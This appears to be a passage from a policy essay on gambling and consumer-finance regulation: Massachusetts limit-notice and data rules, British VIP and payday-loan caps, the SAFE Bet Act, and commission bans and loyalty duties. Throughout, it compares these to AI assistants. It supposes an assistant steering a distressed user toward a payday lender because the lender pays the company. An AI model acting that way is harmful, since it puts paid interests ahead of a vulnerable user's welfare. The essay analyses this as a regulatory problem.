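A regulator can enforce a notice rule without proving exploitation. The Massachusetts sportsbook rule, which took effect on June 1, 2026, is the first American test of a notice rule for betting limits.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 238.30 Redline* requires sportsbooks to give customers "timely notice" of a limit, a specific explanation and the names of the affected markets. Enforcement guidelines the commissioners approved in February set the deadline at 48 hours. According to Edelstein, a sportsbook that cuts a customer's maximum from $75 to $50 and later to $25 must send two notices. Sportsbooks also had to write to customers they had limited years earlier and to customers whose limits had carried over from another state. They must keep the notices so the commission's staff can audit them.

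The staff can prove a violation with only the date of the limit and the notice, both of which the sportsbook holds. One pending allegation of this kind is that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* reports that the staff's memo doesn't give Fanatics' explanation and that the meeting papers announced no penalty.

Deciding whether a notice is specific enough is harder. Commissioner Paul Brodeur had called one operator's suggested wording, "due to a business decision", "kind of offensive". The notices customers received were somewhat better. FanDuel objected to customers exploiting "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing", and BetMGM warned about "low-volume or unusual markets", according to AlienWP (2026). Legal Sports Report points out that customers learn what general kind of behavior led to the limit but not which bets. Nora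 can learn enough from that to know she should take her money elsewhere, but an ordinary bettor limited by mistake would have trouble disputing the decision.

Some bettors reported that sportsbooks closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. A commission spokesperson replied that the rule was aimed at limits and was not written with closures in mind, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. It is unclear from the reports how many accounts were involved or whether the companies were trying to avoid the rule. Even so, a company can escape the duty to explain a limit by closing the account, which is harsher. A similar rule for AI assistants would have to cover closed accounts and quieter changes, such as a switch to a cheaper model.

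The Massachusetts rule doesn't help Paul. His sportsbook has to tell him if it lowers his maximum bet, but not if it raises that limit or assigns him a host.

A notice might not help Elena much either. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. A rule requiring the assistant to disclose the lender's $80 payment would probably help an examiner more than it would help Elena, because the company would have to record every paid recommendation.

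New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires companies that set prices using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The law exempts many financial institutions. More importantly, it doesn't cover using personal data to steer customers toward particular products at fixed prices. Elena's lender charges everyone the same fee, and the assistant personalized only the recommendation. A shopping assistant could likewise show one customer only $2,000 laptops and another only $700 ones without having to display the notice, as long as anyone could buy each laptop at the listed price.

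New York could extend the law to personalized rankings and recommendations. But nearly every answer from an assistant with memory would then carry the notice, and people would soon stop reading it. A narrower rule could require a notice only when a payment to the company influenced the recommendation.

### Limits on data and consent

Massachusetts also restricts how sportsbooks use customers' data. The state Gaming Commission's *Sports Wagering Data Privacy* regulation bars them from promoting specific bets or offers based on a customer's actual or predicted income, debt, medical condition or occupation. They also may not base these promotions on the fact that a customer has stopped betting, which rules out "win back" bonuses, or on a customer's deposit limits, cooling-off periods or communications with third parties. The ban on using third-party communications would seem to stop a sportsbook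 from choosing offers based on what a customer told an outside AI assistant. The list of banned uses has no exception for customers who consent.

Under the same regulation, sportsbooks must analyze customers' behavior to help problem gamblers and must report on this to the commission at least every six months. The regulation allows a company to predict that Paul is in trouble but restricts how the company can profit from the prediction.

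The list doesn't mention losses, the size of bets or the time of day, so a sportsbook can still send Paul credits because he loses $3,000 a month, as long as it doesn't use his salary to choose them. The regulation also bans promotions based on AI or other algorithms that the company knows or reasonably expects to make the platform more addictive. To enforce this, the commission needs evidence of what the company knew or should have expected. A company that never tests whether its promotions are addictive will have fewer incriminating records, so the commission would do better to require the tests.

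If a similar rule covered Elena's assistant, an examiner could prove a violation by showing that the software used her unemployment or debt to select the lender, without proving that she was harmed. The company holds that evidence in the model's inputs and the code that picks offers. But unlike a sportsbook, the assistant needs the same facts to help her. Hiding financial information worked well in flight tests, but a loan assistant that can't consider her lost job may recommend a loan she can't repay. The rule would have to let the assistant use Elena's situation to advise her and bar paid offers from that conversation.

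Asking for Elena's consent would do very little to protect her, at least in Britain. In RTM's case against Sky, the Court of Appeal treated a person's legal capacity as relevant to consent, but not their vulnerability, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026). Elena has legal capacity, so if she ticked a clear, separate box agreeing to personalized loan offers, her consent would probably be valid even on her third night without sleep. RTM's pending appeal to the UK Supreme Court could change this.

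A company would still have to design the request for consent properly. Lopez (2026) points out in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that a pre-ticked box wouldn't be enough, and that the company must be able to show what it told the customer. British gambling companies must also get separate marketing consent for each product and each channel, such as email or text message.

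Elena could instead argue that the company used her data unfairly. The court left this argument open to customers when a company knows their judgment is impaired. Elena may have a stronger case than RTM that the company knew, because she described her situation in writing, while Sky would have had to infer his addiction from his bets. She can request a copy of the conversation from the company. Lopez advises gambling companies to invest in robust safety systems, because a court considering fairness could count the lack of them against a company. If a court agreed with Elena, she could seek compensation.

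### Limits on offers

Other rules restrict the offers. Since October 2020, Britain's Gambling Commission has expected companies to check that a customer can afford his spending and shows no signs of harm before they make him a VIP. A senior executive must be responsible for each company's VIP scheme. The industry's trade body later reported that the number of VIPs had fallen by about 70%. This suggests that many of them would not have passed the checks, though some may have left the schemes for other reasons. The drop doesn't show that those customers lost less money, because a company can remove someone from its VIP list and keep sending him bonuses.

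Britain also requires a basic check for financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court debts, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. The low threshold helps protect customers with small incomes, whom a limit of several thousand pounds would miss. But the check relies on public records, so someone who was spending all his wages and borrowing, as RTM was, could pass it until a lender took him to court.

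New York's gambling regulator formally proposed two rules on October 9, 2026. One would adopt New Jersey's thresholds for identifying at-risk bettors and require sportsbooks to check in with them, and the other would bar sportsbooks from using AI to customize bonuses or bets (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). DraftKings says it already follows the New Jersey thresholds, yet ProPublica found weaknesses in its safeguards a month before the proposal, so the first rule might change little there. The regulator had earlier considered applying the AI ban to every gambling licensee, Gaming Intelligence reported.

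Connecticut's 2026 gambling law, *An Act Concerning Gaming*, began as a bill with a similar aim. The Connecticut General Assembly's official record lists a ban on using AI to target certain bets among the bill's purposes. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so the final law may not contain the ban.

The most ambitious American proposal is the SAFE Bet Act, which would require states to meet federal standards before permitting sports betting. The *SAFE Bet fact sheet* from Rep. Tonko's office says the bill would ban using AI to track a player's habits and offer individual promotions, or to create products such as microbets, which are bets on small events within a game. Sportsbooks would have to check whether a customer could afford to bet more than $1,000 in 24 hours or $10,000 in 30 days. They could not accept credit card deposits or more than five deposits a day from any customer.

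The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Bet Act of 2025* (2025) would also ban rewards worth more than $5 that depend on how much a customer gambles, such as Paul's steak dinners. Another clause would ban compensation "directly or indirectly connected" to a customer's deposits or losses. The clause doesn't specify a recipient, so it might also stop a company from paying VIP hosts a commission.

Kavita Fischer alleges that she made 446 deposits with DraftKings in 92 days. A limit of five deposits a day would have allowed 460 in that time. The affordability check might not have helped either, because it applies to sports bets and she mostly played casino games. The ban on rewards could have helped more if it covered her casino credits.

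The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It failed in the previous Congress, according to Vixio's *SAFE Bet Act Influences State Legislation*, and PolicyRisk's *SAFE Bet Act* lists the current Senate version only as introduced. Its sponsors were still campaigning for it in September 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

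A ban on "AI" promotions also invites arguments about what counts as AI. A sportsbook could use a spreadsheet to find everyone who lost more than $2,000 last month, send them credits, and claim that it had complied. Paul would get the same credit. A ban on the reward itself is easier to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to find out how the sportsbook chose him.

Massachusetts already has a simple rule that matches Elena's case. Sportsbooks there may not advertise payday lenders to customers, refer customers to a lender to finance their betting, or give a lender customers' personal information. If Elena's assistant belonged to a Massachusetts sportsbook, a saved copy of the recommendation would be strong evidence of a violation. Nobody would have to prove that she was distressed, that the assistant knew it, or that Omar got a better answer.

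Governments can also limit what lenders charge. Since 2015, Britain has capped the total fees and interest on a payday loan at the amount borrowed. Under such a cap, Elena could pay at most $500 on top of the $500 she borrowed. This would save her $250, regardless of what the assistant recommended or why.

### Commissions and loyalty

A ban on commissions would remove the company's reason to prefer the payday lender. The examiner would only have to prove that the lender paid for the recommendation. Both companies would have records of the payment, so neither could easily hide it alone.

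Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commissions on new investment advice at the end of 2012, so customers now pay for the advice themselves. That ban doesn't cover loans, but some car dealers had been earning more commission when they charged a customer more interest, and the Financial Conduct Authority banned that arrangement in January 2021. It estimated that customers would save £165 million a year.

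Under the car finance approach, an AI company could still earn a fixed fee. If every lender paid $30 per loan, the company would no longer earn more when its assistant recommended the payday lender over the credit union. But it would still earn more when the assistant recommended a loan than when it told Elena to ask her landlord for another month or apply for emergency rent assistance. A full ban on lenders' commissions is therefore safer for people in financial trouble. With a ban, the company would have to fund those conversations another way, or might decide not to offer financial advice to free users.

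A duty of loyalty would go further by requiring the company to put Elena's interests ahead of its own. To prove a breach, she would have to show that the assistant had a better option available but recommended a worse one for the company's benefit. The duty would cover benefits that a ban on commissions misses, such as extra advertising revenue or a longer conversation. American legislators have proposed duties of loyalty for companies that hold personal data, but Congress has not enacted a general one.

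Courts may be reluctant to create such a duty. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans didn't owe customers loyalty, because the dealers were openly pursuing their own interests in the sale. It still found one borrower's agreement unfair, partly because of an undisclosed commission equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. An assistant that promises to be on the user's side looks less like a car dealer, so Elena might have a better argument than the car buyers did. The company could weaken that argument with a notice saying the assistant earns commissions and may not be impartial.

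A duty of loyalty also gives an examiner less certainty than a ban. If the credit union needed two days to approve the loan and Elena's rent was due that evening, a loyal assistant might reasonably mention the payday lender. Lawyers could argue about whether the assistant was loyal in each conversation. For high-cost loans, where the harm is predictable, a ban on paid recommendations would be easier to enforce. The broader duty is more useful for products that suit some people and harm others.

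### The industry's objections

Sportsbooks argue that rules like those in Massachusetts cost too much. An opponent of the data regulation, quoted in Vixio's *Massachusetts Approves Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulation*, warned that it would "substantially inhibit" operators and reduce the state's tax revenue, with little benefit to consumers. BetMGM kept about the same share of the money bet in Massachusetts in June 2026 as American sportsbooks did nationally in 2025, which is evidence that the restrictions don't destroy the business. But that share doesn't show whether customers bet less than they would have without the rules, so the opponent could still be right about tax revenue.

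The objection that a rule would reduce personalization is stronger when the personalization helps users. A law that barred assistants from using any information about wealth could end the restraint that models showed toward poorer travelers in Wu and colleagues' flight tests. This is a reason to target paid offers and harmful products, but not ordinary advice.

Companies also warn that regulation will push customers to unregulated services. Edelstein (2025), in *Massachusetts May Tell Bettors Why They're Limited, And I Don't Care*, writes that New Jersey bettors whose wagers have been limited use offshore sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. But he blames the sportsbooks' limits for his own move, so in his case the cause was the practice itself, not regulation.

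A rule that banned limits altogether could be expensive for sportsbooks. Edelstein reports that Prime Sports, which accepts large bets from anyone, kept 1.78% of the money bet with it in New Jersey in 2023, lost 1.16% in 2024 and kept 1.16% in most of 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a general ban, because professionals whom other companies have limited gather at Prime and would spread out if every sportsbook had to take their bets.

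Some of the evidence on vulnerable customers comes from payday lending. When the FCA reviewed Britain's price cap on payday loans in 2017, it estimated that borrowers were saving £150 million a year. It found no evidence that rejected borrowers were generally turning to illegal lenders, which critics of the cap had feared. Compulsive gamblers may behave differently, because they may look for another bet every night, while a rejected borrower needs rent money once.

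Prediction markets pose a more immediate problem because a rule for sportsbooks may not cover them. Their operators say they sell financial investments, and the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates them. *美民主黨議員促賭博改革 防沉迷、護消費權益* (何, 2026) reports that the SAFE Bet Act's sponsors have introduced a second bill to add consumer protections and hand supervision to the states. Prediction market operators oppose that bill. The American Gaming Association, which represents legal gambling companies, opposes federal regulation of sports betting and says state regulators already protect consumers. In October 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of the sponsors, extended his investigation of VIP programs to prediction markets (SBC Americas, *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets*, 2026).

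A law for AI assistants could leave the same kind of gap if it covered only chatbots. A lender could move the same software into its own app, call it a budgeting tool and recommend the same loan to Elena there. Lawmakers could prevent this by regulating paid recommendations of high-cost loans in any product. Some users might instead run a model on their own computers. If no lender pays for its answers, that would remove the commission that caused the problem, although the model could still give bad advice.
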